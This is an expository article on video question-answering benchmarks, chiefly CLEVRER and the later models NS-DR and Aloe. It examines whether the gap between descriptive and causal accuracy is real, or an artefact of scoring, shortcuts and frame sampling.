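# Do video and vision-language models that describe well also answer causal questions?

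## The four kinds of question and how answers are scored

In video question answering, a computer program must answer a question about a video, asked in ordinary language. The program is now usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of videos and questions with known answers.

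Since 2019, models tested on several benchmarks have done well on questions about what a video shows and worse on questions about why something happened, what comes next, or what would have happened otherwise. Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) reported this pattern in *CLEVRER*, a benchmark of simulated collisions, and sorted the questions into these four types, which much later work has kept. They took this as a sign that a model must grasp dynamics and causal relations as well as recognise objects and events. The descriptive-causal gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on the first type of question and its accuracy on the other three types. Whether the gap is real, and what it means if it is, depends a good deal on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers.

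Suppose a twelve-second clip shows a person who takes an empty cup from a shelf, fills it under a running tap, turns off the tap and walks towards a table. The clip ends when the person is two steps from the table. A descriptive question about this clip might be "Was the cup full or empty when the person took it from the shelf?" An explanatory question would be "Which action filled the cup?" and a predictive question would be "Where will the cup be a few seconds after the clip ends?" A counterfactual question would be "If the person had never turned on the tap, would the cup hold any water at the table?" The causal questions are the explanatory, predictive and counterfactual ones.

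The descriptive question requires recognition, which can be hard when it involves counting or the order of events. The explanatory question requires a model to pick out the cause from events that are all on screen. For example, the person took the cup from the shelf before it was full, but that did not fill it. The answer to the predictive question is not in the video, so a model has to continue the motion or work out what the person is trying to do. The premise of the counterfactual question contradicts the video, so a model that reports the full cup shown there gets the answer wrong.

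What ties these questions to causes, in household scenes, is the object state: a property that an action can change, such as open or closed, full or empty, whole or cut. An action has preconditions, which are states that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the states it leaves behind. Jia, Lei and colleagues, in *EgoTaskQA*, a benchmark of 2022, turned this into a rule. One action depends causally on another if the earlier action's effect on some object fulfils a precondition of the later one. In their example a person takes a cup out of a microwave and then hands it to somebody else, and the change that the first action makes to the cup is what allows the second. Applying the rule to every pair of actions in a clip gives a tree of dependencies. If one deletes the filling of the cup from such a tree, carrying the cup to the table is still possible but drinking from it is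 not. The counterfactual question therefore has a definite answer, and the answer follows from what depends on what, which mere order in time would not settle. (Counterfactuals also have a formal theory, in which one changes a single cause and recomputes whatever depends on it.)

Not every benchmark uses these four names. *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) calls predictive questions "anticipation" and has no separate explanatory type. It adds planning questions, about the steps towards a goal or a person's reasons for an action, and hypothetical questions, about what else could happen in the same scene.

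### How a video reaches a model

To give a VLM a video, software picks out still frames at intervals, and an encoder turns each frame into tokens, the units a language model also uses for words. The model receives the frame tokens in chronological order, together with the question's tokens, and produces its answer from the whole sequence. According to Google, its Gemini models take one frame per second by default and use 66 or 258 tokens per frame, depending on the resolution. At those rates, the cup clip would come to twelve frames and roughly 800 or 3,100 tokens. Google advises developers to place the question after the video.

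Anything that happens between two frames is lost. If the person turns off the tap in half a second, sampling once per second catches the movement about half the time. Google warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate, and some of its newer models can instead select which parts of a video to load and how densely. Research tests often sample even less frequently. Foss and colleagues gave the commercial models ten frames per clip, or about one frame every 2.5 seconds, since their clips average 24.8 seconds. This is a problem for causal questions because the missing moment may be the cause.

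*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from such moments. In a sample of 300 of its questions, 87.7% of the events that decide the answer lasted a second or less. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of all the questions correctly at one frame per second, 38.3% at five and 36.3% at eight, against a human reference of 84.33%. Models also failed when they had the frames they needed. Human reviewers looked at the frames that several freely downloadable models had received at eight frames per second, and judged them sufficient for the answer in 278 to 291 of the 300 sampled questions, depending on the model. On those questions the models scored between 21.2% and 31.6%. Liu and colleagues chose their videos for brief events, so the figures do not carry over to slower scenes, but they show that a wrong answer can mean either that the model never received the frame that matters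 or that it received the frame and misread it.

### Chance, blind models and people

An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. The lowest baseline is chance, the score expected from random guessing, which is 20% for a question with five options and one right answer, and 25% with four options.

A blind baseline is the score of a model that reads the question and any answer options but does not see the video. It can be far above chance. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) ran Gemini 3.6 Flash on six multiple-choice benchmarks with and without the video. On NExT-QA, which has many questions about why people act as they do, it scored 86.7% with the video and 40.3% without. On EgoSchema, which uses egocentric video (filmed from the point of view of the person acting), it scored 80.6% with the video and 47.6% without. Chance is 20% on both.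 Across the six benchmarks, the model kept about half of its accuracy without the video, but part of that was luck. After subtracting chance from both scores, the blind score was 29% of the score with the video.

Such a margin comes from a shortcut, a cue in the wording or the images that gives the right answer without the reasoning the question is meant to test. In questions about object states, Jia and colleagues observed that the verb indicates which property changes, since washing goes with cleanliness, pouring with emptiness, and cutting with shape. A model asked what changed about the cup when the person poured something can therefore answer almost without using the images. Other shortcuts include ruling out implausible wrong options and having been trained on the benchmark, and a blind score alone cannot distinguish between these shortcuts.

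Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, put the correction into a formula. Let *c* be chance and let *ε* be the largest margin over chance that any tested shortcut reaches. A model with accuracy *s* then has a residual of

*s* − *c* − *ε*,

which is simply its accuracy minus that of the best shortcut. In their audit of 115 video benchmarks, models that never saw a frame came within five points of the full-video score, or passed it, on 35. On 51 benchmarks they also shuffled the frames, and a median of 96% of the accuracy remained. That is an uncomfortable result for anyone interested in causes, since a model that explains an outcome equally well from shuffled frames is probably not using the order of events to do it.

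Blind models do worse on some benchmarks. In *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a blind model scored 23.8% on four-option questions, slightly below chance. But that model was Qwen3-8B, which is fairly small, and scores depend on which blind model is used. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that cannot take video at all, scored 45.0% on the benchmark VideoMME, while the older VLM Video-LLaVA scored 39.9% with the video. Foss and colleagues removed every question that one text-only model could answer, and a different text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, still answered about 25% of the remaining questions correctly.

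CausalVQA asks each question in two versions, with the wrong options reworded and the order changed, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. The right option keeps its wording and the wrong ones keep their meaning, so a blind model with fixed preferences would tend to choose the same answer twice. It would be right about 20% of the time, rather than the 4% expected from two independent guesses among five options. The blind model's 25% therefore shows some leakage, but less than a comparison with 4% suggests. The leakage is also uneven, with the blind model scoring 34.83% on counterfactual questions and 18.75% on anticipation. Blind baselines are most useful when reported for each question type, since a gap between types can arise merely because one is easier to guess.

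Human scores provide the upper reference point. In CausalVQA, people scored 90.63% on descriptive questions and 76.57% on counterfactual ones, so a similar gap of 14 points in a model would not be evidence of a special defect. Human baselines also have flaws. No participant saw both versions of a question, so the human scores are for single versions while the models' are for pairs, and requiring both versions lowers the models' scores by 10 to 12 points. When Foss and colleagues showed people only the last frame of each clip, participants still scored 71.83%, so a good part of the benchmark can be answered from general knowledge and one still image.

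Errors in the answer key can also lower a human score. For EgoTaskQA, Jia and colleagues had workers judge the answers their software had generated for 50 questions in each category, which gave a human score of 74% on explanatory questions. The remaining questions may be hard, or some of their generated answers may be wrong. Errors in answer keys are not rare in this field. Piercy and colleagues checked LVBench, a widely used benchmark of long videos, by hand and corrected 20.5% of its answers.

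### One option or the whole question

The scoring method alone can produce a gap between descriptive and causal accuracy. In CLEVRER, a descriptive question takes a one-word answer. A causal question lists two options if it is predictive and up to four otherwise. Any number of them may be right, so the model has to accept or reject each one. Yi and colleagues report both per-option accuracy, the share of single options the model judges correctly, and per-question accuracy, the share of questions on which it judges every option correctly.

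Suppose a model's per-option accuracy is 80% and its errors are independent. Its per-question accuracy on four-option questions, which requires getting all four options right, is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

| Per-option accuracy | Two-option questions fully right | Four-option questions fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 25% | 6% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% |

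Errors are seldom independent. A model that misreads a clip tends to get several options wrong at once, so the same number of errors affects fewer questions. If a model judges 80% of options correctly, the share of four-option questions it gets fully right can range from 20%, when no question contains more than one error, to 80%, when every question with an error has all four options wrong. The 41% figure is only a reasonable middle case.

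If this model also answers 80% of descriptive questions correctly, a table of results will show 80% beside 41%, although the model is right equally often on each single judgement. The two figures therefore cannot be compared directly. In the results of Yi and colleagues, random guessing scores 29.2% on descriptive questions and, per question, 8.1% on explanatory, 25.5% on predictive and 10.3% on counterfactual ones. Even random guessing therefore produces a gap of about 20 points between descriptive questions and both explanatory and counterfactual ones.

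Switching to per-option accuracy does not make the comparison fair, because guessing then yields 50% and causal performance looks too good. Correcting for chance, by measuring how far each score has moved from chance towards 100%, does not fix the problem either. With the same underlying ability, the invented model gets 72% of the way on descriptive questions (taking 29.2% as chance), 60% per option, and 37% per four-option question. It is safer to use the same format for every type of question, or to compare each type with the blind and human scores for that type.

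Answer format affects scores outside CLEVRER as well. When Piercy and colleagues removed EgoSchema's answer options and had Gemini 3.6 Flash answer in its own words, the model's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 22.6% or 30.2%, depending on which of two language models judged the answers. On QBench-Video, one blind run scored 17.3% with the released scoring program and 50.8% with a more tolerant one, mostly because the released program rejected answers written as a letter in brackets.

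A descriptive-causal gap can therefore have several causes. The model may lack causal structure, a representation of what depends on what that would let it work out the result of a change. It may misperceive the video and reason soundly from mistaken facts. It may represent the dependencies correctly but predict motion too imprecisely to tell whether two objects will meet. Shortcuts may raise its descriptive scores more than its causal scores, or hide a gap by doing the opposite. The scoring may also be stricter for one kind of question than for the other.

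## CLEVRER: questions about colliding objects (2019)

CLEVRER stands for Collision Events for Video Representation and Reasoning. Yi and colleagues built it because, in their view, most video benchmarks tested how well a model recognises patterns in complicated images and language, and neglected cause and effect. They therefore kept the images simple. The videos show cubes, spheres and cylinders, in metal or rubber and in eight colours, that slide across a plain surface and collide. The objects resemble those in CLEVR, a 2017 benchmark of 100,000 computer-drawn still images and about a million questions. The simple scenes rule out clutter and poor lighting as reasons why a model might describe a video correctly but fail to explain it.

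The benchmark has 20,000 five-second videos. A physics engine simulated seven seconds of motion for each one, and Yi and colleagues withheld the last two seconds, which contain the answers to the predictive questions. An event is an object entering the scene, an object leaving it, or two objects colliding. The simulation records where every object is at every moment, so the list of events is complete and nobody had to label the videos by hand.

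Software then generated more than 300,000 questions from templates, roughly 220,000 of them descriptive, 34,000 explanatory, 14,000 predictive and 37,000 counterfactual. Each question comes with a functional program, a series of small operations that computes the answer. For "What colour is the first object to collide with the yellow cube?" the program would take all collisions, keep those that involve the yellow cube, pick the earliest, find the other object in it and return that object's colour. Running the program on the simulation's records gives the correct answer. For every counterfactual question, the physics engine first repeats the simulation without one of the objects, so none of these questions is about an object being heavier or faster than in the video.

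### One chain of collisions

For the explanatory questions, Yi and colleagues needed a rule for responsibility that software could apply, so they connected the objects and events of each video in a causal graph. Each object links to the first event it takes part in, and each event links to the next event that involves the same object. An object or event is "responsible for" another event if a path of links leads from it to that event.

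*Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) reprints the questions and answer keys for a few of the videos. One video contains a grey cube, a brown metal cube, a yellow cube, a red rubber cube and a metal cylinder. The grey cube enters and hits the brown cube, which later hits the yellow one.

One descriptive question is about the shape of the metal object that is standing still when the red cube enters, and the answer is "cylinder". The explanatory question is which of four things is *not* responsible for the collision between the brown and yellow cubes: the presence of the grey cube, the grey cube's entrance, the presence of the red cube, or the collision between the grey and brown cubes. The grey cube's entrance leads to its collision with the brown cube, which leads to the brown cube's collision with the yellow one. The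 correct answer is the presence of the red cube, because it plays no part in this sequence.

The predictive question is whether the grey cube will next hit the red cube or the cylinder. In the withheld two seconds, it hits the red cube. A counterfactual question lists four collisions, and the model must accept or reject each as something that would happen without the red cube. The grey cube would still hit the brown one, and the brown one would still hit the yellow one, but the grey cube would not hit the cylinder or the yellow cube.

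Asking what would happen without the grey cube would be harder. The graph marks the grey cube as responsible for the collision between the brown and yellow cubes, but it doesn't show whether they would have collided without the grey cube. If the brown cube was already sliding towards the yellow one, they might have collided anyway, and the only way to find out is to run the motion again without the grey cube. In CLEVRER, "responsible for" means that a chain of contacts leads to the event, which is a weaker condition than that the event would not otherwise have happened.

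The rule is also looser than ordinary usage. In *CLEVRER-Humans*, Mao, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge the causal relations in 50 of the videos. People agreed with only 62% of the relations that count as causal under the rule, although the rule covered 96% of the relations that people judged causal. In one of the disagreements, a rubber sphere hits a cube and leaves the scene. Under the rule, a metal sphere is responsible for the rubber sphere's exit, but Mao and colleagues point out that the rubber sphere would have left anyway. A model that answers as most people would can therefore lose marks on explanatory questions. This is a serious concern for a general model that has never seen the rule applied, but less so for the 2019 models, which trained on thousands of CLEVRER's own questions and could in principle have learned the rule from them.

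### How the models of 2019 scored

Yi and colleagues trained several existing networks on half of the videos and tested them on others. MAC, a network designed for CLEVR's still images, was the strongest at description. It works through a question in steps, attending at each step to some of the words and some parts of the image. Their adaptation to video, MAC (V), also attends to some frames more than others. A second version, MAC (V+), also uses information about individual objects, learned from labels for their outlines, colours and shapes. TVQA+, a model made for questions about television clips, also had object labels. IEP and TbD-net translate the question into a program whose steps are small neural networks. An LSTM, a network for processing text, read only the question and served as a blind baseline.

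In the table, the causal columns give per-question accuracy followed by per-option accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.2 | 8.1 / 50.1 | 25.5 / 50.7 | 10.3 / 50.1 |
| LSTM (blind) | 34.7 | 13.6 / 59.7 | 23.2 / 50.6 | 3.1 / 53.8 |
| IEP (V) | 52.8 | 14.5 / 52.6 | 9.7 / 50.0 | 3.8 / 53.4 |
| TbD-net (V) | 79.5 | 3.8 / 61.6 | 6.5 / 50.3 | 4.4 / 56.1 |
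| TVQA+ | 72.0 | 23.7 / 63.3 | 48.9 / 70.3 | 4.1 / 53.9 |
| MAC (V) | 85.6 | 12.5 / 59.5 | 16.5 / 51.0 | 13.7 / 54.6 |
| MAC (V+) | 86.4 | 22.3 / 70.5 | 42.9 / 59.7 | 25.1 / 63.5 |

MAC (V) shows the well-known contrast, with 85.6% on descriptive questions and between 12.5% and 16.5% on the other three types. Much of that drop comes from the per-question measure, but the per-option scores are still hardly better than chance. MAC (V) got 80% of the way from chance to a perfect score on descriptive questions, 19% on explanatory options, 2% on predictive ones and 9% on counterfactual ones. The answer formats alone would produce some difference, but far less than 60 points, so the gap is real for MAC (V).

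On explanatory questions, the LSTM baseline, which received no video, classified 59.7% of the options correctly, compared with 59.5% for MAC (V), which did receive the video. MAC (V)'s above-chance accuracy on these options could therefore have come entirely from their wording.

Several models did worse than random guessing on predictive questions, which needs explaining. In CLEVRER exactly one of the two predictive options is right. (A baseline that always gives the most frequent answer got 50.0% of these options and 0.0% of the questions, which can only happen if every question has one right and one wrong option.) A model that judges the options separately may accept both or reject both, and then it has one option right and the question wrong. Let *q* be a model's per-question accuracy and *t* the share of questions on which it accepts both options or rejects both. Its per-option accuracy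 is then

*q* + *t*/2.

For MAC (V) this gives *t* = 2 × (0.510 − 0.165), or 69%, which is the share of predictive questions on which it gave two answers that could not both be right. If it had to choose one option and picked at random in these cases, its expected score would equal its per-option accuracy of 51%, against a chance level of 50%. TVQA+ would score 70% on the same basis, so it had learned something about what happens next, while MAC (V) had learned practically nothing.

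Adding information about objects to MAC (V), which gives MAC (V+), raised descriptive accuracy by less than one point, but it raised per-option accuracy by 11 points on explanatory questions and by about 9 on the other two types. MAC (V) evidently scored well on descriptive questions without following each object through the video. Many descriptive questions are about a single colour or shape, which a model can identify from a few frames, whereas missing one collision breaks a causal chain.

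The training data may also have held the models back, since it contains about fifteen times as many descriptive questions as predictive ones. But this imbalance does not explain the pattern well, because TVQA+ did better on predictive questions, the rarest type, than on either of the other causal types.

Yi and colleagues inferred from these results that a model has to represent objects, their dynamics and their causal relations. In their laboratory's announcement, they described the models as good at perception but poor at every question about cause and effect. Hao (2020) made a broader claim in *A Hybrid AI Model Lets It Reason about the World's Physics*, a report for MIT Technology Review, which presented the dataset as revealing "just how bad AI is at reasoning". The scores support only the narrower claim that a handful of networks, trained on one kind of scene, had learned to describe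 such scenes without learning to answer causal questions about them.

### NS-DR, a model in four parts

Yi and colleagues also built a model of their own, NS-DR (Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning), which follows their inference closely. It divides the work among four parts:

1. A video frame parser, which is a neural network for detecting objects, goes through the frames and lists each object with its outline, position, colour, material and shape.
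2. A question parser translates the question and each answer option into a functional program of the kind that comes with CLEVRER's questions.
3. A dynamics predictor, a network named PropNet, learns from the objects' tracks how they move and how they push one another. It can continue the motion after the last frame, or start again from the beginning with one object missing.
4. A program executor, which is hand-written code, runs the question's program on the objects and events that the other parts supply.

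For the explanatory question about the brown and yellow cubes, the executor finds the collision between them and checks whether each option is among its ancestors in the causal graph. For the predictive question, it retrieves the collisions that PropNet predicts will happen after the video ends. To answer what would happen without the red cube, it looks for each of the four collisions in PropNet's rerun of the scene without that cube.

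NS-DR scored 88.1% on descriptive questions. On explanatory, predictive and counterfactual questions, it scored 79.6%, 68.7% and 42.2% per question, and 87.6%, 82.9% and 74.1% per option. It beat MAC (V+) by about 2 points on descriptive questions and, per question, by 57, 26 and 17 points on the three causal types. NS-DR differs from MAC in several ways at once, and any of them might be responsible for the gains, so these figures support using objects and explicit dynamics less strongly than they seem to.

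### What the NS-DR result supports

One difference is that NS-DR's frame parser trained on frames with labelled outlines and attributes, and its question parser on sample programs. Yi and colleagues list this as a limitation, since such labels are hard to obtain for real video. In *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) tested how much the labels matter. Their model, DCL, is divided into similar parts but learns colours, shapes and collisions from the questions and answers alone. It scored 82.8% on explanatory, 82.0% on predictive and 46.5% on counterfactual questions, better than NS-DR on all three. When they added the labels for attributes and events, none of the three scores changed by more than one percentage point.

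DCL still learned from 1,000 sample programs, but IEP and TbD-net also used programs, and neither got more than 14.5% of any type of causal question fully right. Extra labels therefore do not account for NS-DR's lead over the baselines, which leaves the model's design as the explanation.

The objection is more serious here because, as Ding, Hill and colleagues observe, NS-DR has "the core logic of CLEVRER built-in". Its executor contains a function for finding ancestors in the causal graph, and Yi and colleagues used ancestry in that graph to determine the correct answers to the explanatory questions. NS-DR's code therefore already contained the rule that MAC had to learn from examples. Using NS-DR on CATER, a benchmark about objects hidden inside containers, would require rewriting the executor, because its code for collisions and removed objects would not help there.

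With the rule in place, an explanatory question becomes a test of perception. Ishay, Lim and colleagues showed this in *Modular Enhancements to a Neuro-Symbolic Model with Causal and Temporal Constraints* by improving only NS-DR's tracking. Where one object hid another, they filled the gap in the hidden object's track with a smooth line. They also used the top of each object's outline as its position, because the top is hidden less often than the centre. These changes raised the explanatory score from 79.6% to 99.8%, so almost all of NS-DR's explanatory errors had come from misjudging what was on screen. The 57-point lead over MAC (V+) is weak evidence on whether a network could learn the rule itself, or would need a dynamics module to do so.

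Predictive and counterfactual questions are a better test of explicit dynamics, because the executor has no answer to look up until PropNet, the learned dynamics model, has produced one. Ishay, Lim and colleagues traced most of the errors on predictive questions to PropNet, and about 89% of PropNet's errors were collisions that happened in the simulation but that it failed to predict. When they replaced it with a much simpler simulator that continues each object's path in a straight line, per-option accuracy rose from 82.9% to 90.8%.

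The counterfactual score of 42.2% has a similar explanation. NS-DR answers every counterfactual question by simulating the whole video again from the first frame, and small errors grow as the simulation runs. If an object's direction is off by three degrees, the object will be about half its width out of place after travelling ten widths. It may then hit its neighbour at the wrong angle or miss it, which makes every later collision in the chain unreliable.

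Ishay, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Think before You Simulate*, found a way to avoid much of this. Their program builds a causal graph of the collisions in the video to work out which objects the removal could affect, and from what moment. If the question removes a blue object, for example, a collision between two objects that the blue one never influenced can be taken directly from the video, without simulation. This applied to 20,558 of the 33,051 answer options for the validation videos, or 62%. NS-DR had judged 75.3% of those options correctly by simulation, and using the observed collisions instead raised this to 95.1%. Accuracy on the remaining options stayed at 71.8%, since the simulator was the same. Overall accuracy therefore rose from 74% to 86% without any better prediction of motion. With the simpler simulator added, the version by Ishay and colleagues got 78.3% of the counterfactual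 test questions fully right.

This repair uses causal structure in a simple sense, because it depends on knowing what the removed object could have influenced. It also exposes a weakness of the benchmark. If the video answers most of the options, a model can get many counterfactual questions right by reporting what the video shows. Ding, Hill and colleagues also found this when they audited the questions.

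Better simulation helps too. In *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2021) replaced PropNet with a physics engine. Their system, VRDP, guesses each object's velocity, mass and bounciness, then simulates the video. It compares the simulated tracks with the observed ones and adjusts its guesses until they fit. The version with the same kind of executor and object labels as NS-DR got 84.3% of counterfactual questions fully right, twice NS-DR's score.

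VRDP's counterfactual score depended heavily on the order in which it fitted the physical parameters. When Ding, Chen and colleagues fitted them all at once, the score was 49.6%. Fitting the starting positions and velocities first, from the frames before any collision, raised it to 74.1%. Fitting the masses and bounciness on gradually longer stretches of the video raised it to 84.3%. The executor and its causal rules were the same in all three runs, so the 35-point rise came entirely from a more accurate account of the motion. *PhysMind* (2026), which rebuilds each video as a simulation, also has its largest advantage over general models on counterfactual questions.

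NS-DR's low counterfactual score is therefore poor evidence that it lacked causal structure. It had the causal graph and the right procedure, but it failed because it could not predict the objects' motion precisely enough. Imprecise motion prediction might also have caused MAC's counterfactual errors, although its near-chance explanatory scores show that it had other problems.

These pipelines confirm half of what Yi and colleagues inferred. Object tracks, an accurate simulator and the right causal rules are together enough to answer most of CLEVRER's questions. It is less clear whether a model needs them as separate, built-in parts, because every system that did well in this comparison had them. The baselines lacked them and failed, but they were also older designs, and most had no representation of individual objects. Settling the question would require testing a network that represents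 objects but has no simulator or causal rules in its code.

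## Aloe: a trained network without a causal module (2020)

Ding, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built Aloe (Attention over Learned Object Embeddings). The network represents objects but has no symbolic executor, separate physics module or causal graph. It learns from CLEVRER's videos, questions and correct answers, without the object labels or sample programs that the modular systems needed.

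### How Aloe answers a question

Aloe takes 25 frames from a video and shrinks each to 64 by 64 pixels. A network named MONet then divides every frame into eight slots. For each slot, it produces a mask giving the probability that each pixel belongs to that slot's object, and it compresses the masked pixels into a vector of 16 numbers. MONet learns this by rebuilding the frames from the vectors, so nobody has to mark where the objects are.

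This gives 25 × 8 = 200 vectors for the whole video. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, takes these vectors together with one vector for each word of the question and, if the question is multiple-choice, each word of one answer option. In each of the transformer's 28 layers, self-attention updates every vector with information from all the others, in proportions that the network learns to set. The vector for a cube in an early frame can therefore draw directly on the vector for a sphere in a late frame, or for the word "sphere" in the question. One extra vector gathers the information needed for the answer, and a small network turns it into a word (for descriptive questions) or into the probability that the option is true (for multiple-choice questions).

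MONet sometimes puts the same object into different slots in different frames, so the transformer also has to match the vectors that represent the same object. Ding and colleagues plotted the transformer's attention for one video and found that it stayed on the same two objects when their slots changed.

During training, Aloe also has to infer hidden objects. The training program blanks out one slot in every frame, and the transformer has to reconstruct the missing vector from everything else. If *μ* is the missing vector and *μ′* is the transformer's output in its place, the added loss is the sum over all blanked slots of

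‖*f*(*μ′*) − *μ*‖²,

where *f* is a simple linear map that Aloe learns along with the rest. Training minimises this sum, with a small weight, together with the errors on the questions.

The task this loss sets is closer to filling a gap than to forecasting as a physics simulator does, because an object hidden in one frame is often visible a frame earlier or later. Ding and colleagues also tried versions in which the network had to predict objects several frames beyond the visible ones. They expected these to teach it more about motion, but hiding one object per frame worked better.

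### Scores with and without each part

The strongest modular system at the time was DCL, by Chen, Mao and colleagues. To answer a counterfactual question, DCL represents the scene as a graph with one node per object, deletes the removed object's node, and predicts the motion of the other objects step by step. The table compares DCL with Aloe and four altered versions of Aloe. The causal columns give per-question accuracy in per cent.

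| Model | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCL | 90.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 46.5 |
| Aloe | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |
| Aloe without self-attention | 45.4 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 9.9 |
| Aloe without object vectors | 74.9 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 32.4 |
| Aloe with frame-by-frame attention | 80.6 | 87.4 | 73.5 | 55.1 |
| Aloe without the added loss | 91.0 | 92.8 | 82.8 | 68.7 |

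Aloe beat DCL on every type of question, and by 29 points on counterfactual ones. It did better on explanatory questions than on descriptive ones, even though explanatory questions are scored more strictly. The 18-point drop from descriptive to counterfactual questions may be mostly due to scoring. Assuming four options per question and independent errors, 75.6% per question corresponds to about 93% per option, which is nearly the descriptive score. Counterfactual accuracy also varied the most of the four question types between training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

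Explicit simulation remained useful. VRDP, which fits a physics engine to each video, later reached 84.3% on counterfactual questions. But Aloe, which has no such engine, had already scored within nine points of that and well above the modular systems of its time.

Aloe's accuracy on counterfactual questions depends on self-attention. Ding and colleagues removed self-attention by replacing the transformer with four ordinary layers that had more parameters in total (20 million against 15 million). Counterfactual accuracy fell to 9.9%, the same as random guessing.

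One version of Aloe replaces the object vectors with a grid of patches cut from each frame's features, which it gives to the transformer. This version was worse at describing the videos than MAC (V), which also had no object information, but far better at explaining them. It scored 74.9% on descriptive questions and 66.1% on explanatory ones, compared with 85.6% and 12.5% for MAC (V). The comparison is imperfect because the patch version's image network had already been trained on questions about still images of similar objects.

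Frame-by-frame attention first relates the objects within each frame to one another, then relates only whole frames. It lowered counterfactual accuracy by 20 points. Ding and colleagues suspect that when the model matches a cube to the same cube in another frame, it also picks up information about everything else in that frame, which makes the cube's representation less distinct.

Without the added loss, Aloe's score on counterfactual questions fell by only 7 points and was still 22 points above DCL's. The loss mattered much more when there were fewer answers to learn from. When only half of the training videos had answers, Aloe scored 37% on these questions with the loss and 13% without it. Both scores are far below the 75.6% it reached with the full set of answers, so Aloe's performance depends on a very large supply of worked examples.

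*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) took the idea of hiding objects further. Nam and colleagues trained a separate network to predict how object vectors change over time, and hid some objects in every observed frame except the earliest. Because a hidden object's own track is missing, the network has to infer its motion largely from the objects around it. They then trained Aloe to answer questions from the predicted vectors. Its counterfactual accuracy was 47.7% when no objects were hidden during the predictor's training and 68.8% when four of the seven slots were hidden, with only the training task changed. Unlike the original Aloe, this system has a separate predictor of motion, but it has no causal graph, and Nam and colleagues do not claim that it identifies the true causal relations.

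### A test of causal inference from still images

Ding and colleagues used the same Aloe architecture for two benchmarks that are not about collisions. CATER is about objects hidden inside containers, and ACRE tests whether a model can work out causes from a few observations.

*ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) adapts an experiment from developmental psychology in which a machine lights up whenever a "Blicket" is on it. The model sees six images of different objects on the machine, with the light on or off, and then has to decide whether another set of objects would turn the light on. It can answer yes, no or undetermined. Suppose two cylinders turn the light on together and neither ever appears alone. Either one might be the sole cause, so the right answer for a single cylinder is "undetermined". Counting how often an object and the light go together gives the wrong answer, because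 each cylinder has appeared only with the light on.

Zhang and colleagues found that neural networks did badly on questions like this one. Their own system, NS-Opt, which fits an explicit causal model to the six images, also did badly. It got 13.5% and 16.1% of these questions right on two test sets that differed systematically from the training data, compared with about 33% for guessing. Aloe got 78.8% and 94.5%. In the second set, NS-Opt did better than Aloe (88.4% against 71.2%) on one kind of question, which requires combining evidence from several images.

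An explicit causal model was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score on ACRE. But the two systems had different tasks, since Aloe learned from thousands of solved problems, many with the answer "undetermined", whereas the causal part of NS-Opt had only the six images in the problem it was solving. Aloe's result shows that a network can learn a rule of causal inference from many examples, while children in the original experiments managed with a handful of demonstrations.

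### Counterfactual questions that need no counterfactual

Ding and colleagues also checked whether CLEVRER's counterfactual questions test what they are supposed to test. They wrote a program that uses the simulator's own records to find out which objects had influenced one another. In about 47% of the counterfactual questions, the object to be removed had not hit anything, so removing it changes nothing. Of the other 53%, about 45% can be answered correctly by treating them as descriptive questions, because every collision in the options has the same status with the object as without it. The share of counterfactual questions that a good description of the video would answer is therefore

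0.47 + 0.45 × 0.53 ≈ 0.71,

or about 71%.

Ding and colleagues argue that knowing when a question can safely be answered by ignoring the removal itself takes counterfactual reasoning. This is true of a model that answers some questions from the video and works out the others. But a model that ignored the removal every time would not need to know which questions were safe. If it perceived all the collisions correctly, it would get about 71% of the questions right, which is close to Aloe's 75.6% and far above DCL's 46.5%. Aloe's overall score is therefore weak evidence that it reasons about what would have happened otherwise.

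The remaining 29% of questions are better evidence. Ding and colleagues selected them so that a model that ignored the removal would get none of them fully right. Aloe got 59.8% of them right, far above guessing, so it does take the removal into account. Combined with the overall score, this implies that Aloe got roughly 82% of the easier questions right. The 22-point difference may arise because long chains of collisions are harder to follow, but part of it could come from Aloe reporting what the video shows.

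The audit covers only one shortcut. A network might also learn to predict the same collisions as in the video, except those that followed from contact with the removed object. This rule takes some account of which events depend on others, but it involves no simulation. It fails when, without the removed object, another object would still have reached its neighbour or would have hit something new. Ding and colleagues did not test how many of the hard questions a network could answer using this rule.

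The audit also changes how the older results should be interpreted. MAC (V+) scored 86.4% on descriptive questions but only 25.1% on counterfactual ones, 46 points less than accurate description alone would have earned. It was not reliably comparing the collisions in the options with those in the video, so its low score is not good evidence of a specific inability to imagine alternatives.

Aloe shows that a model can score well on CLEVRER's causal questions without a hand-built causal module. A model may still need causal structure to do so, and Aloe may have learned some representation of what depends on what. The ablations support part of what Yi and colleagues concluded, because Aloe did much worse without vectors for individual objects. Aloe may also have learned regularities that hold only in this simulator, since it trained on about 10,000 videos with the same kinds of object, surface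 and physics as the test videos. Ding and colleagues list the use of synthetic data as a limitation, along with possible hidden biases in the benchmarks.

### What happened in other scenes

*ComPhy* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2022) took account of the audit and left out counterfactual questions about objects that interact with nothing. Its counterfactual questions also change a hidden property instead of removing an object. A question might ask what would happen if the sphere were lighter or carried an electric charge, and the model has to infer the actual masses and charges from how the objects move. After training on ComPhy, Aloe got 20.8% of counterfactual questions fully right, compared with 12.5% for a blind baseline and 52.9% for people.

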